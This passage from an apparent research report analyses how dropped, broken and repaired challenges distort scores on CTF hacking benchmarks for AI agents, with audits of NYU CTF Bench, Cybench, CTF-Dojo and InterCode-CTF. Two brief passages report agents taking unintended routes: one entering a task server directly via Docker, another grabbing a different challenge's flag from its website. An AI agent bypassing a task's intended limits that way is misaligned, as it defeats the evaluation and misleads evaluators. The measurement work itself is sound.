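Comparisons are even less reliable when two research groups have dropped different challenges. Groves and Couper show that a comparison between two survey groups can mislead if one group responds less often, even when the gap between respondents and nonrespondents is the same in both. Similarly, two equally able models will get different scores if one tester drops the hard challenges that no longer start and the other repairs them.

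### Progress over time

When successive models take the same test, the error in the measured improvement is e times the difference between the improvement on kept challenges and that on dropped ones. Suppose half the pool is missing and, over a year, the best model's solve rate rises from 40% to 70% on the kept challenges and from 20% to 50% on the dropped ones. The published score is 10 points too high in both years, but the 30-point improvement is correct. If the solve rate on the dropped challenges had risen only to 30%, the score on the full pool would have improved by 20 points instead of the published 30.

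Near the top of the scale, the published trend can understate improvement. If a model goes from 95% to 100% on the kept challenges and from 50% to 80% on an equal number of dropped ones, its published score rises by 5 points, while its score on the full pool rises by 17.5 points.

Some researchers avoid this ceiling by measuring progress in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains the method used by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR gives each of 228 software tasks a "human time", the time a professional takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the human time of tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing.

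A trend in time horizons can be stable even when their level is not. METR calculated horizons for tasks that models complete 50% and 80% of the time, and the 80% horizons were much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that in METR's 2025 analysis, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. This agreement is only indirect evidence about the effect of exclusions, because both figures come from the same tasks.

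Missing tasks can still limit what a time horizon measures. According to METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a horizon always depends on the set of tasks, and measuring a very long one requires difficult tasks that take people a long time. Success on such tasks is often so complex that a person has to grade it. A test that accepts only automatic grading therefore tends to exclude the long tasks that are most needed as models improve.

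Measured trends in hacking ability also depend on the choice of tasks. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. AISI describes its set of cyber tasks as narrow, so the newer estimate may not hold for kinds of work missing from that set.

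A trend in scores can also be wrong because the set of surviving challenges changes between tests. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 challenges, a score of 60%. A year later, 10 of the challenges it failed no longer start, and a tester drops them. The same model now solves 30 of 40 and scores 75%, without any improvement. To avoid this, testers can compare old and new models only on challenges that worked in both years.

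## What benchmark builders report leaving out

Readers need to know how many challenges the builders left out to estimate how far the exclusions could distort a score. Knowing the categories and difficulty of those challenges makes the estimate more precise. Some builders publish more of this information than others, and the most complete account covers a single round of one competition.

### One round of CSAW

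The qualifying round of the 2023 CSAW competition had 37 challenges. In their 2024 study, Shao, Chen and colleagues scored language models automatically on 26 of them. They left out the other 11 (30% of the round), which were the image challenge, the Discord challenge and the nine incident response challenges. They gave a reason for each exclusion.

The remaining 26 challenges were six pwn, six rev, four crypto, four web, four misc and two forensics. The automated test had no incident response challenges, although that had been the largest category in the round.

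GPT-4 solved 12 of the 26 challenges at least once in ten attempts, a score of 46%. If it had failed all 11 missing challenges, its score on the whole round would have been 32%, and if it had solved them all, 62%. The 32% figure describes the test system as it was, which could not show the model an image or judge an incident report. A better-equipped system might have produced any score from 32% to 62%.

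The researchers also ranked the models against the 1,176 human teams that had entered the round, recalculating each team's score on the same 26 challenges. GPT-4 ranked 135th with 1,319 points. This probably overstates GPT-4's standing slightly, because the human teams had divided their time among all 37 challenges. Any hours they spent on incident response earned them nothing in the recalculated scores, while GPT-4 spent all its attempts on challenges that counted.

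The automated test left out incident response challenges. The researchers' other test, which used a human go-between, allowed them, but its detailed results cover 21 challenges from other categories. The study therefore does not show how the models would have done on incident response.

### NYU CTF Bench

Several of the same researchers then built NYU CTF Bench. Shao and colleagues started with a database of 568 CSAW challenges (567 in their conclusion) from 2011 to 2023. They validated 200, all from 2017 or later, so the benchmark leaves out about 65% of the database.

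The benchmark's builders give no individual reasons for leaving out the other 368 challenges, only the general one that they had not finished validating. A list of challenges that had failed a check would show which kinds tend to break, but an unvalidated challenge may work perfectly. The 65% is a fair measure of how much of the database is missing from the score, but it does not mean that two thirds of old CSAW challenges no longer run.

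Some of the missing challenges almost certainly ran. The automated test of the 2023 qualifying round used 26 challenges, but the benchmark contains only 22 from that round, so it omits at least four that the researchers had already tested. *HackWorld* lists 26 web challenges from the CSAW collection, dating from 2013 to 2023. The validated set has only 19 web challenges, so at least seven of the 26 are not in it.

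GPT-4's points total for the 2023 qualifying round fell from 1,319 in the first study to 300 in the second. The missing challenges may explain part of the fall, since a single challenge can be worth up to 500 points. But the researchers also cut attempts from ten to five and revised their test system, so comparing the two totals cannot isolate the effect of the exclusions.

The benchmark has no incident response challenges, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it is also short of web and forensics challenges. Their counts by year suggest that the unfinished validation contributed to this shortage. The benchmark includes 41 challenges from 2023, more than from any other year, and their category mix differs from that of the previous six years.

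| Category | 2017–2022 (159 challenges) | 2023 (41 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| crypto | 29% | 15% |
| forensics | 5% | 17% |
| pwn | 21% | 15% |
| rev | 26% | 22% |
| web | 8% | 15% |
| misc | 11% | 17% |

Web and forensics challenges are much more common in the year that the benchmark covers most fully. The benchmark has no web challenges from 2018, no forensics challenges from 2019 or 2020, and neither kind from 2022. The 2022 competition had 29 challenges in the qualifying round and 26 in the final, and the benchmark includes 25 of those 55. Web is a standard category, so the missing 30 probably included some web challenges.

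One would expect this pattern if the builders validated self-contained files sooner than challenges with servers or bulky evidence. The counts don't prove that they did, because CSAW's organisers may have set more web and forensics challenges in 2023. Counting the categories in CSAW's public repositories would settle the question and let anyone calculate the category-mix effect for every published score on the benchmark.

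The lack of challenges from 2011 to 2016 is also hard to interpret. The builders may have tried and failed to revive those challenges, or they may have started with recent years and not yet reached them.

### How Cybench chose its tasks

Zhang and colleagues chose competitions first, then individual challenges. They looked for recent competitions aimed at professionals and scored each on what share of its challenges worked, how easy the challenges were to run, and whether the organisers had published good solutions. The 40 tasks came from four competitions.

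| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of first solve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved everything |
| SekaiCTF, 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each challenge's release |
| GlacierCTF, 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the event |
| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Estimates from the organisers' messages |

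Scoring whole competitions in this way can exclude challenges that work. If half the challenges at an event fail to start, the event gets a low score, and the working half may be excluded too. This is more likely to happen to events that rely on complicated servers than to events that mostly hand out files. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for the competitions they rejected and no totals for the four they used, so readers can't calculate from the paper what share of the source pool is missing.

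For the individual tasks, the researchers wanted a wide range of categories and a smooth spread of difficulty. They chose tasks whose first solve times rise by roughly equal ratios. The first team to solve each task took 11 minutes or less on eleven of the 40 tasks and more than two hours on another eleven. The median first solve time is about 52 minutes. The longest is 24 hours and 54 minutes, for a cryptography task called Robust CBC, and the next longest is 7 hours and 34 minutes.

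The researchers chose this spread, so it can't be used to infer how difficulty was distributed in the original competitions. A model that could solve only the tasks that a human team had solved within an hour would score 55% on Cybench. The same model would solve less than half of the challenges at a competition where most took teams longer than an hour. Predicting that result from the Cybench score would require knowing the competition's own mix of difficulty.

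Choosing tasks by first solve time also limits how hard they can be. A challenge that no team solved has no first solve time, so it cannot be placed on the scale. This made no difference at Hack The Box, where eight teams solved every challenge, but it may have excluded other events' hardest challenges.

Faulty tasks can raise an agent's score as well as lower it, and Zhang and colleagues did more than most builders to check the tasks they kept. They note that many published challenges cannot be built or solved. For each of their own tasks, they added a script that carries out the solution and a program that reruns the script and compares the result with the correct flag. They also read the agents' runs and found one in which the agent had entered the task's server directly through Docker instead of exploiting the intended flaw, so they moved the server out of the agent's reach.

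The checks favour tasks that a program can solve from start to finish. The agent's standard instructions are also to ignore images and videos, so a challenge that depends on looking at a picture would have been a poor fit.

### Losses before CTF-Dojo's builders began

CTF-Dojo is a collection for training agents, not for testing them, but Zhuo and colleagues describe their choice of source in more detail than most benchmark builders. They considered five archives of old challenges:

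- a large GitHub collection maintained by a user called Sajjadium
- a catalogue that the CTF team r3kapig keeps on the note-taking site Notion
- the CTF section of CryptoHack, a site for learning cryptography
- archive.ooo, which preserves challenges from DEF CON
- the CTF Archive of pwn.college, a teaching site run from Arizona State University

They chose the last archive because most of the others were poorly maintained, inconsistently formatted or narrow in range. They give CryptoHack as an example of a narrow range but do not say which archives had the other faults.

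Gupta and colleagues, who run the pwn.college collection, name the Sajjadium and r3kapig archives among those with poor instructions and missing files. They describe archive.ooo more favourably. It holds the DEF CON challenges from 2018 to 2021, either on live servers or with clear instructions for running them. CTF-Dojo left out that archive, so it probably lacks some challenges that still worked, from one of the world's most demanding competitions.

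Zhuo and colleagues removed only three challenges from the archive they had chosen, leaving 658. They removed these three because they also appeared in the benchmarks on which they planned to test their models. They excluded less than 0.5% of the archive, so the formula for exclusion error would give them an almost perfect score, even though only 21 of the 658 challenges (3.2%) are web challenges.

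The shortage of web challenges already existed in the archive. By December 2025 the archive had grown to 700 challenges, of which 261 were crypto, 168 pwn, 125 rev and only 26 web. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the imbalance. They rebuild challenges from whatever files the organisers published, and volunteers contribute others they want preserved. Every challenge runs in the same container image, which easily accommodates a crypto script, but a website may need its own database and web server. If this made the archive's maintainers less likely to preserve web challenges, the shortage is survivorship bias that arose before CTF-Dojo's builders made any decisions.

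The archive's category mix now matters for testing as well as training. According to Gupta and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST has included the archive in the evaluation software of its AI centre, CAISI. Unless testers reported each category separately, their results on the archive would depend heavily on crypto challenges and hardly at all on web challenges.

### Category mix compared

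The three collections have quite different category mixes.

| Category | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| crypto | 52 (26.0%) | 16 (40.0%) | 228 (34.7%) |
| forensics | 15 (7.5%) | 4 (10.0%) | 38 (5.8%) |
| pwn | 39 (19.5%) | 2 (5.0%) | 163 (24.8%) |
| rev | 51 (25.5%) | 6 (15.0%) | 123 (18.7%) |
| web | 19 (9.5%) | 8 (20.0%) | 21 (3.2%) |
| misc | 24 (12.0%) | 4 (10.0%) | 85 (12.9%) |
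| Total | 200 | 40 | 658 |

Crypto is the largest category in all three. They differ most in their shares of web and pwn tasks. Web's share is six times as high in Cybench as in CTF-Dojo, while pwn's share is five times as high in CTF-Dojo. Some of the labels are also arbitrary. One Cybench task belonged to both web and misc, and the researchers counted it as web because that label was more descriptive.

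Zhuo and colleagues' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, illustrate how much the mix of categories can matter. On CTF-Dojo, the model solved 62% of web challenges, only 15% of pwn challenges, and between 41% and 47% in each of the other four categories. Overall it solved 36.2%.

With the same six solve rates, the overall rate is 38.9% for NYU CTF Bench's category mix and 44.7% for Cybench's. A model with unchanged skill in every category would score more than 8 points higher on Cybench's mix than on CTF-Dojo's, mostly because Cybench has less pwn and more web. The web solve rate is based on only 21 challenges, so the exact difference is uncertain, and newer models may have different weak points.

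The model's actual scores were much lower, at 18.2% on NYU CTF Bench and 30.0% on Cybench. The comparison is rough, because Zhuo and colleagues report pass@1 for the two benchmarks and only an overall solve rate for CTF-Dojo. Even so, the gaps of about 21 and 15 points are larger than any difference the category mix produces in this calculation. Challenges in the same category evidently differ a great deal in difficulty between collections.

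### Difficulty compared

The three collections don't share a difficulty scale. NYU CTF Bench includes CSAW's points and lists the round each challenge came from, with 125 from qualifying rounds and 75 from finals. Cybench has first solve times. Zhuo and colleagues describe CTF-Dojo only as "multi-level", although the archive behind it keeps the original points from 50 competitions.

Challenge writers assign points based on how difficult they expect human players to find each challenge, but those points did not always match what early models found difficult. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 beat the median human team in the 2022 final but earned no points in the 2023 qualifying round, where some challenges were worth only 50 points. Chance may have played a part, since the model solved few challenges overall. Its training data may also have included solutions to the older challenges.

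First solve times record what people actually did, but they depend on who took part and how the event was organised. Hack The Box had 4,493 teams and GlacierCTF had 831, so the fastest team at Hack The Box was probably faster for a challenge of equal difficulty. The clock also starts when the organisers release a challenge, not when a team opens it, so an easy challenge that everyone ignored for the first hour would look hard.

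Some of the first-solve times are estimates. For Hack The Box, Zhang and colleagues checked only the eight teams that solved every challenge, so they would have missed a team that was quicker on one challenge but failed another. For MOTP, the HKCert login challenge, they found a message posted 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event that announced the first solves. The organisers had released a second set of challenges after 4 hours. Because MOTP was labelled "easy", the researchers assumed it was in the second set and recorded a time of 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the true figure could be more than five times as high.

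Labels for the level of a whole competition are cruder still. Zhuo and colleagues class CSAW as university level and Cybench as professional level, but all three proprietary models they tested did better on Cybench. One likely reason is that Cybench was designed to cover a range of difficulty and includes many tasks that a good team solves in minutes. Its mix of categories probably contributed too. Faults in the CSAW-based NYU CTF Bench may also have contributed, since *Cyber-Zero* (2025) found that several of its challenges lacked working container files.

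Difficulty and category are also correlated within Cybench. Five of its eight longest tasks are crypto, including the three hardest from SekaiCTF 2022. The first teams to solve its two pwn tasks took 42 and 75 minutes. A perfect score on Cybench therefore would not show whether a model can solve pwn challenges that take a strong team several hours, which are among the challenges most relevant to attacks on real software.

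### What newer benchmarks publish

Builders of newer test sets tend to describe what they looked for more fully than what they rejected. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, published in April 2026, required challenges to be solvable entirely through a terminal, have visible intermediate steps and run reliably on isolated virtual machines. The builders took all ten of their main challenges from the practice site HackMyVM, partly because it offers public solutions and manageable difficulty. They state that they did not try to collect the hardest challenges available, and they put 20 harder ones in a separate set.

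In early trials, agents made partial progress on some of the ten main challenges but never obtained the final flag, which requires full control of the machine. Readers could easily take a low score on this set to mean that agents fail at hard challenges, but the builders had chosen moderate ones.

*CTFExplorer* (2026) contains only web challenges, 40 in total, from six sources, including nine from NYU CTF Bench, eight each from HKCert and SekaiCTF, and seven from Hack The Box. An agent faces several running at once and has to discover which services are vulnerable. The builders used services that keep no lasting record of earlier requests, so every run starts the same way. That rule could exclude challenges in which an attack depends on stored data or changes to a user's account. The challenges taken from NYU CTF Bench also reflect that benchmark's earlier exclusions.

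Selecting challenges that have published solutions, as Cybench and *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* did, is a sensible way to confirm that they can be solved. It may also remove hard or obscure challenges, because players cannot write up a challenge that none of them solved. Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 write-ups from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, and could match them to only 150 of their 658 challenges. A builder who relied on CTFtime alone would have lost about three quarters of the collection, though the matching probably missed some write-ups and organisers sometimes publish solutions elsewhere.

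Exclusion counts as complete as those for the 2023 CSAW round are hard to find. The closest recent equivalents come from papers that reuse a benchmark. *CyberEvolver*, for instance, reports dropping eight challenges from NYU CTF Bench and keeping 192, but the published category counts still add up to 200. Zhuo and colleagues also use 192 challenges and give category counts that add up to 200. Readers therefore cannot work out how many challenges remain in each category.

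### Exclusion, choice and the competitions themselves

Exclusion most clearly affected incident response, which is missing from both CSAW test sets. The category was large in the 2023 round, and the researchers explain why they left it out. Exclusion probably also caused the shortage of web and forensics challenges in NYU CTF Bench, given the builders' own account and the uneven counts by year. The size of that effect is unknown because nobody has published how many of the 568 challenges fall into each category.

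Other imbalances result from decisions about what to measure. By design, Cybench uses recent challenges from professional competitions, spread evenly across difficulty levels, and *CTFExplorer* includes only web challenges.

CTF-Dojo has few web challenges because the archive Zhuo and colleagues used has few. They did not remove any, but they could have avoided the shortage by drawing on several archives.

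Some differences between CTF challenges and real systems come from the competitions themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that CTF challenges are short enough to solve in a few days, usually involve a few files of at most a few hundred lines each, and contain deliberately planted flaws. Real systems can have unintended flaws and thousands of files.

The prominence of crypto is harder to explain. Zhuo and colleagues say crypto makes up a large share of the challenges their models solved because modern competitions emphasize it. But crypto challenges are also the easiest to preserve, and that alone could make crypto the largest category in all three collections. In the one CSAW round with a full count, the automated test kept four crypto challenges, and at most two of the 11 excluded challenges were crypto. Crypto therefore made up between 11% and 16% of the round, compared with 26% of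 NYU CTF Bench. One round is too little to show that preservation caused the difference, and counting every CSAW challenge by category would be a much better test.

It is also unclear why Cybench has only two pwn tasks. The researchers may have found few pwn challenges that fit the range of difficulty they wanted, or the competitions with the best pwn challenges may have scored badly on ease of running. A list of the rejected competitions and challenges would distinguish between these explanations.

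## What fails to rebuild, and what repair recovers

Researchers who reuse a benchmark sometimes have to repair or drop broken challenges. Two teams have listed by name the faults they found in *NYU CTF Bench*, and their lists show which kinds of challenge fail and which can be repaired with enough effort.

### Twenty-six suspect challenges

Lee and colleagues checked the benchmark so they could compare agents' scores on it with results from live competitions. They found 26 challenges that seemed to need changes and sorted them by cause.

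| Problem | Challenges | Repaired | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions for building the container are missing | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| The files refer to an internal network or a dead web address | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Essential challenge files are missing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| False alarm | 5 | – | 0 |

The false alarms contained fake flags, hidden files or odd error messages that the original author had apparently included on purpose, so the researchers left them alone. The researchers repaired 10 of the 21 real faults. Missing build instructions were the easiest to fix because someone with the rest of the challenge can write new ones by hand, but nobody can rewrite a lost challenge file without knowing what it contained.

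The paper gives inconsistent counts of repaired challenges. The text reports five repairs among the seven challenges with network or address problems but names only four, and the paper's list of individual challenges also marks four. That makes 10 losses according to the text and 11 according to the list. The list is safer to use because it gives a result for each challenge.

Lee and colleagues also start from 210 challenges, but do not explain why they have ten more than the 200 that Shao and colleagues published. They scored 180, which is the number left after subtracting all 26 suspect challenges and four that they had used to develop their software. This suggests that they did not score even the repaired challenges. But their results suggest that they did score repaired challenges. Every web solve rate they report is a multiple of one fifteenth, so they must have scored 15 web challenges,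 which is the original 19 minus the four web challenges they lost. Excluding every suspect web challenge would have left only 10.

### Why running services fail more often

Most of the losses are in two categories. The next table leaves out the false alarms and uses Shao and colleagues' original 200 challenges as the baseline.

| Category | Original set | Faulty | Repaired | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
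| web | 19 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| pwn | 39 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| crypto | 52 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| forensics | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| rev | 51 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| misc | 24 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Web and pwn lost 9 of their 58 challenges (16%), and the other four categories lost 2 of 142 (1%). If the 11 losses had been random, web and pwn would have accounted for at least nine of them only about 3 times in 10,000. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, since two more successful repairs would have cut the loss rate for web from 21% to 11%.

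Most web and pwn challenges need a running service, which has more parts that can break than a few saved files do. Suppose each part has a 97% chance of surviving and a challenge fails if any part is missing. A challenge with two parts then has a 94% chance of surviving, and one with eight parts has a 78% chance.

A challenge's category is only a rough guide to whether it needs a service. Zhuo and colleagues note that some crypto challenges run an interactive server too. They also note that reverse-engineering challenges usually supply a program to download, and forensics challenges supply evidence to examine offline. Both of the crypto challenges that Lee and colleagues repaired had network or address problems.

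Lee and colleagues restored half of the faulty web challenges and none of the five faulty pwn challenges. Two of the pwn challenges had lost essential files, so they could not be repaired. With so few cases, we can only guess why the other three failed. They may have been harder to rebuild than websites because an exploit can depend on the exact compiled program and library, whereas a website often works on a slightly different server.

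The comparison may also exaggerate how much more reliable plain files are. A tester notices a dead server at once, but a file with a missing section or a wrong stored flag opens normally, and the agent fails. Zhuo and colleagues found four challenges with wrong flags in the archive they used for CTF-Dojo. They noticed only because their models kept submitting the same rejected answer, which they then confirmed against solutions published by human players. In one case, the model restored the missing first four bytes of a PDF and submitted the flag it read there, but the checker rejected it. At least three of the four challenges consisted only of files, and a test of whether containers start would have passed them all.

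### A second audit found different faults

*Cyber-Zero*, an earlier paper by the five researchers behind CTF-Dojo, audited *NYU CTF Bench* and found ten faulty challenges. The researchers repaired two, both in reverse engineering. One lacked the network name and port an agent needs to find the challenge server, and the other lacked the configuration file that starts its container. They dropped the other eight (five web, two crypto and one forensics). The web and crypto challenges had incomplete Docker network settings, and the forensics challenge had lost files.

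Only one challenge, the web challenge scp_terminal, was beyond repair in both audits. Lee and colleagues rebuilt three of the eight that the earlier team had given up on, and they report no problem with the other four. The earlier team kept ten of the eleven challenges that Lee and colleagues lost. The teams also disagreed about a reverse-engineering challenge called RansomwaRE, which one team repaired and the other treated as a false alarm.

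Some of this disagreement about which challenges still work may arise because researchers use different copies of a benchmark. EnIGMA's developers repackaged several benchmarks to work with their widely used hacking agent. According to *Cyber-Zero*, the EnIGMA copy of InterCode-CTF includes the files that Wei and colleagues had found missing from one challenge. The EnIGMA copy of *Cybench*, however, has a misspelt network address that cuts one challenge off from its server, while the original has the correct address.

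The teams may also have checked challenges differently. *Cyber-Zero* describes challenges that could not be set up, while Lee and colleagues also looked for missing files that make a challenge unsolvable even if it starts normally.

The failure rate for web challenges was high in both audits, with five of 19 lost in one and four of 19 in the other. The pwn result appears in only one audit, because the earlier team dropped no pwn challenges. Six of the eight challenges that team lost came from 2023, the newest year in the benchmark, which supplied only 41 of the 200 challenges. Age therefore does not explain the team's losses, and those six challenges had probably been packaged badly from the start.

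### The 192-challenge version

Dropping eight challenges leaves 192, which *Cyber-Zero* breaks down as 51 crypto, 51 rev, 38 pwn, 24 misc, 14 web and 14 forensics. That is one more crypto challenge and one fewer pwn challenge than Shao and colleagues' figures would give, so *Cyber-Zero* apparently puts one challenge in a different category.

The CTF-Dojo paper reports 192 challenges, but its category counts add up to 200. Its scores fit only the smaller number. One model scored 10.4% and another 14.1%, which correspond to 20 and 27 solved challenges out of 192, and no whole number of challenges out of 200 gives either percentage. Zhuo and colleagues evidently scored the models on 192 challenges but printed the category counts for the full set of 200.

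The 192 challenges still include the ten that Lee and colleagues could not repair. If those ten are unsolvable in this version too, a perfect agent would score 94.8%. That hardly mattered for the models in the CTF-Dojo paper, the best of which scored 18.2%. But if a model scored close to 94.8%, a reader could easily mistake the missing 5 points for a limit on its ability.

### Reweighting barely changes the score

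Lee and colleagues publish solve rates by category, so readers can calculate how much the change in category mix moved their scores. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two different agent programs, and allowed three attempts per challenge. The solve rates below are averages over the six combinations of model and agent program. The number of challenges scored in each category can be worked out from the percentages they report.

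| Category | Average solve rate | Challenges scored | Original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| misc | 26.7% | 20 | 24 |
| rev | 18.4% | 47 | 51 |
| web | 17.8% | 15 | 19 |
| pwn | 10.8% | 34 | 39 |
| crypto | 10.3% | 50 | 52 |
| forensics | 4.8% | 14 | 15 |
| All | 14.5% | 180 | 200 |

Weighting each category's solve rate by its share of the 180 scored challenges gives an average of 14.5%. The paper's overall scores average 14.4% because one of them differs from its category results by a single challenge. Weighting the same solve rates by the original category counts gives 14.7%, so the change in category mix lowered the score by about 0.2 points.

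The effect is small partly because the losses offset each other. These agents did better than average on web challenges and worse on pwn, so losing some web challenges lowered the score and losing some pwn challenges raised it. The 180 challenges also leave out several misc and rev challenges that worked. If only the 11 lost challenges were missing, the score would be 14.9%, slightly too high instead of slightly too low.

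The category shares also changed very little. Crypto's share rose from 26.0% to 27.8%, and no other category moved by more than about 1.2 points. Even if all 19 web challenges had disappeared, the average would have fallen by only 0.3 points. Much larger gaps between categories would also have little effect on the average. A model that solved half of the pwn challenges and 95% of everything else would score 86.5% on the 180 challenges and 86.2% on the original mix.

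None of this shows whether the missing challenges were harder than others in the same category. The agents' average on the original set would be 13.1% if they solved none of the 20 missing challenges and 23.1% if they solved them all. If they solved them half as often as the rest, the average would be 13.8%, making the published score 0.7 points too high, a bigger error than the change in category mix produced.

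Weak evidence suggests that the broken challenges are harder. Five of the eight that *Cyber-Zero* dropped came from CSAW finals, although finals supplied only 75 of the 200 challenges. Lee and colleagues' agents succeeded in 3.4% of attempts at finals challenges and 6.5% of attempts at challenges from qualifying rounds. But if challenges broke at random, five or more of the eight would still come from finals about one time in seven.

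A separate solve rate for the ten challenges that Lee and colleagues repaired could provide better evidence, because it would show how agents do on challenges that another tester might have dropped. The sample is small, though, and would still exclude the challenges that nobody could repair.

### Automatic rebuilding

In both audits, people fixed challenges one at a time. Zhuo and colleagues automated this work for CTF-Dojo with CTF-Forge, a program that uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write the files each container needs.

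The program first uses a challenge's description and the way it checks the flag to decide whether it needs a server. The model then receives the list of files, the archive's notes on running the challenge, and advice for its category. For a website, the model sets up a web server. For a pwn challenge, it installs the required libraries and uses socat to connect the vulnerable program to a network port. It then writes two more files, one that gives the container an address on the test network and one that contains the description and flag.

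Of the 658 rebuilt challenges, 650 passed the automatic checks that the container starts and its service responds. Zhuo and colleagues do not give the categories of the other eight, so it is unclear whether web and pwn challenges were again the most likely to fail.

A service that accepts network connections may still be impossible to exploit. The model might have installed the wrong version of a library, put the flag where the intended attack cannot reach it, or left out a file that the service needs only at a later step.

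The researchers' method allows for such mistakes. Before each attempt, they changed details of the container such as port numbers, file locations and installed packages. They did this partly to stop agents from relying on fixed details, and partly because a new configuration might work where an earlier one had been wrong. After four attempts per challenge, DeepSeek-V3 had solved 217 challenges with varied containers and 156 with fixed ones, while Qwen3-Coder had solved 211 and 169. Some of the improvement may have come from replacing faulty set-ups with working ones, but varied conditions may also have led the agents to try different approaches, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

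Solving a challenge is much stronger evidence that its rebuild works, because the agent has to get from the starting files to the correct flag. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder together solved 274 of the 658 challenges, sometimes with hints from human players' published solutions.

| Category | Challenges | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| crypto | 228 | 141 (62%) |
| forensics | 38 | 17 (45%) |
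| misc | 85 | 36 (42%) |
| rev | 123 | 52 (42%) |
| web | 21 | 8 (38%) |
| pwn | 163 | 20 (12%) |

The other 384 may still work, since both models were fairly weak by current standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with hints, solved 34 of the 163 pwn challenges, so at least 14 more of those work than the table shows. Even so, the evidence that challenges work is weakest for pwn, where a rebuild can most easily go wrong without anyone noticing. For most pwn challenges, the results don't show whether the challenge is hard or faulty.

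Logs of failed attempts do not always show whether the agent or the challenge was at fault either. When Lee and colleagues examined failures on pwn challenges, they often found that the agent's script was waiting for output that the program never sent. This can happen because the agent misunderstood a working program, or because the service was faulty even though the agent did everything right.

Running a known solution against a rebuilt challenge would show whether it can still be solved, and Zhang and colleagues did this for all 40 challenges in *Cybench*. This is harder for CTF-Dojo, because Zhuo and colleagues could match published solutions to fewer than a quarter of its challenges, and someone would have to turn each solution into a working script. A newer model could confirm that many of the rest work by solving them, but any challenge it failed would remain in doubt.

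## One benchmark, different subsets

The two audits of *NYU CTF Bench* resulted in two versions of the benchmark, and their scores are not directly comparable. InterCode-CTF, the set of 100 high-school challenges from the practice site picoCTF, has had the same problem for longer. At least five teams have scored agents on it, using sets of different sizes.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general system for testing how models write and run code, and showed that it could also handle CTF challenges. For each CTF challenge, the benchmark stores a problem statement and the correct flag. Some challenges also direct the agent to picoCTF's servers. When picoCTF shut down a server, the statement and flag stayed in the benchmark with nothing to mark the challenge as broken. Yang and colleagues checked their database and command-line tasks by confirming that the reference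 answers earned full marks. That check would not find a broken CTF challenge, because the stored flag would earn full marks even with the server gone.

When the benchmark's creators tested GPT-4, it solved 40 of the 100 challenges. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research compare that result with three later ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, the EnIGMA agent solved 72 of 100, and Palisade's own best agent solved 81 of 85. These scores date from 2023 and 2024 and don't indicate what current models can do, but they show how much the choice of challenges can affect a comparison.

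### What each team dropped

| Team | Dropped | Reasons | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors, EnIGMA | 0 | – | 100 |
| *Cyber-Zero* | 9 | 7 need picoCTF servers that have closed, 2 need vision | 91 |
| Wei and colleagues | 10 | The same 9, plus 1 with missing files | 90 |
| Turtayev and colleagues | 15 | 12 need unavailable internet resources, 2 need vision, 1 relies on a website that has changed | 85 |
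| Google DeepMind, as listed by Turtayev and colleagues | 22 | The same 15, plus 7 with no reason listed | 78 |

The last row conflicts with DeepMind's reported result of 24 out of 81. Either the list of exclusions has three challenges too many or the total of 81 is wrong. The discrepancy has little effect on the score, which is 29.6% with 81 challenges and 30.8% with 78.

All four teams that dropped any challenges dropped the same nine, but they disagreed about the rest. *Cyber-Zero* kept the six others that Turtayev and colleagues dropped. It used EnIGMA's repackaged copy of the benchmark, which may have included replacements for some lost material. If the six do not work in that copy either, a perfect agent would score at most 93.4%. The best model trained for the paper solved 75 of 91 challenges (82.4%), which is below that limit.

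Internet access may explain some of DeepMind's seven extra exclusions. Turtayev and colleagues describe a run in which their agent, while working on Challenge 16, visited the website for Challenge 54 and submitted the flag it found there. Both challenges are among the seven. The website was evidently still running in 2024, so an agent with internet access could solve Challenge 54, but a team testing offline would have had to drop it.

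Two smaller decisions also affect the totals. Turtayev and colleagues corrected the format of the stored flag for Challenge 15, which could have made the checker reject a correct answer. They also kept two identical challenges to make their results easier to compare with earlier ones, so their set of 85 contains 84 distinct challenges.

### Comparing the scores on the same challenges

The published totals do not show which challenges each agent solved, but they limit what it could have scored on another team's set. EnIGMA's agent, for example, solved 72 of the full 100. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100, so it solved between 57 and 72 of the 85 they kept, depending on how many of the dropped challenges it had solved.

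| Test | Published score | Possible score on the 85 | Possible score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original test | 40/100 (40%) | 29–47% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0, Google DeepMind | 24/81 (30%) | 28–36% | 24–46% |
| EnIGMA | 72/100 (72%) | 67–85% | 72% |
| Best model trained for *Cyber-Zero* | 75/91 (82%) | 81–88% | 75–84% |
| Best agent, Turtayev and colleagues | 81/85 (95%) | 95% | 81–96% |

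(The ranges for Gemini assume that DeepMind dropped the 22 listed challenges.)

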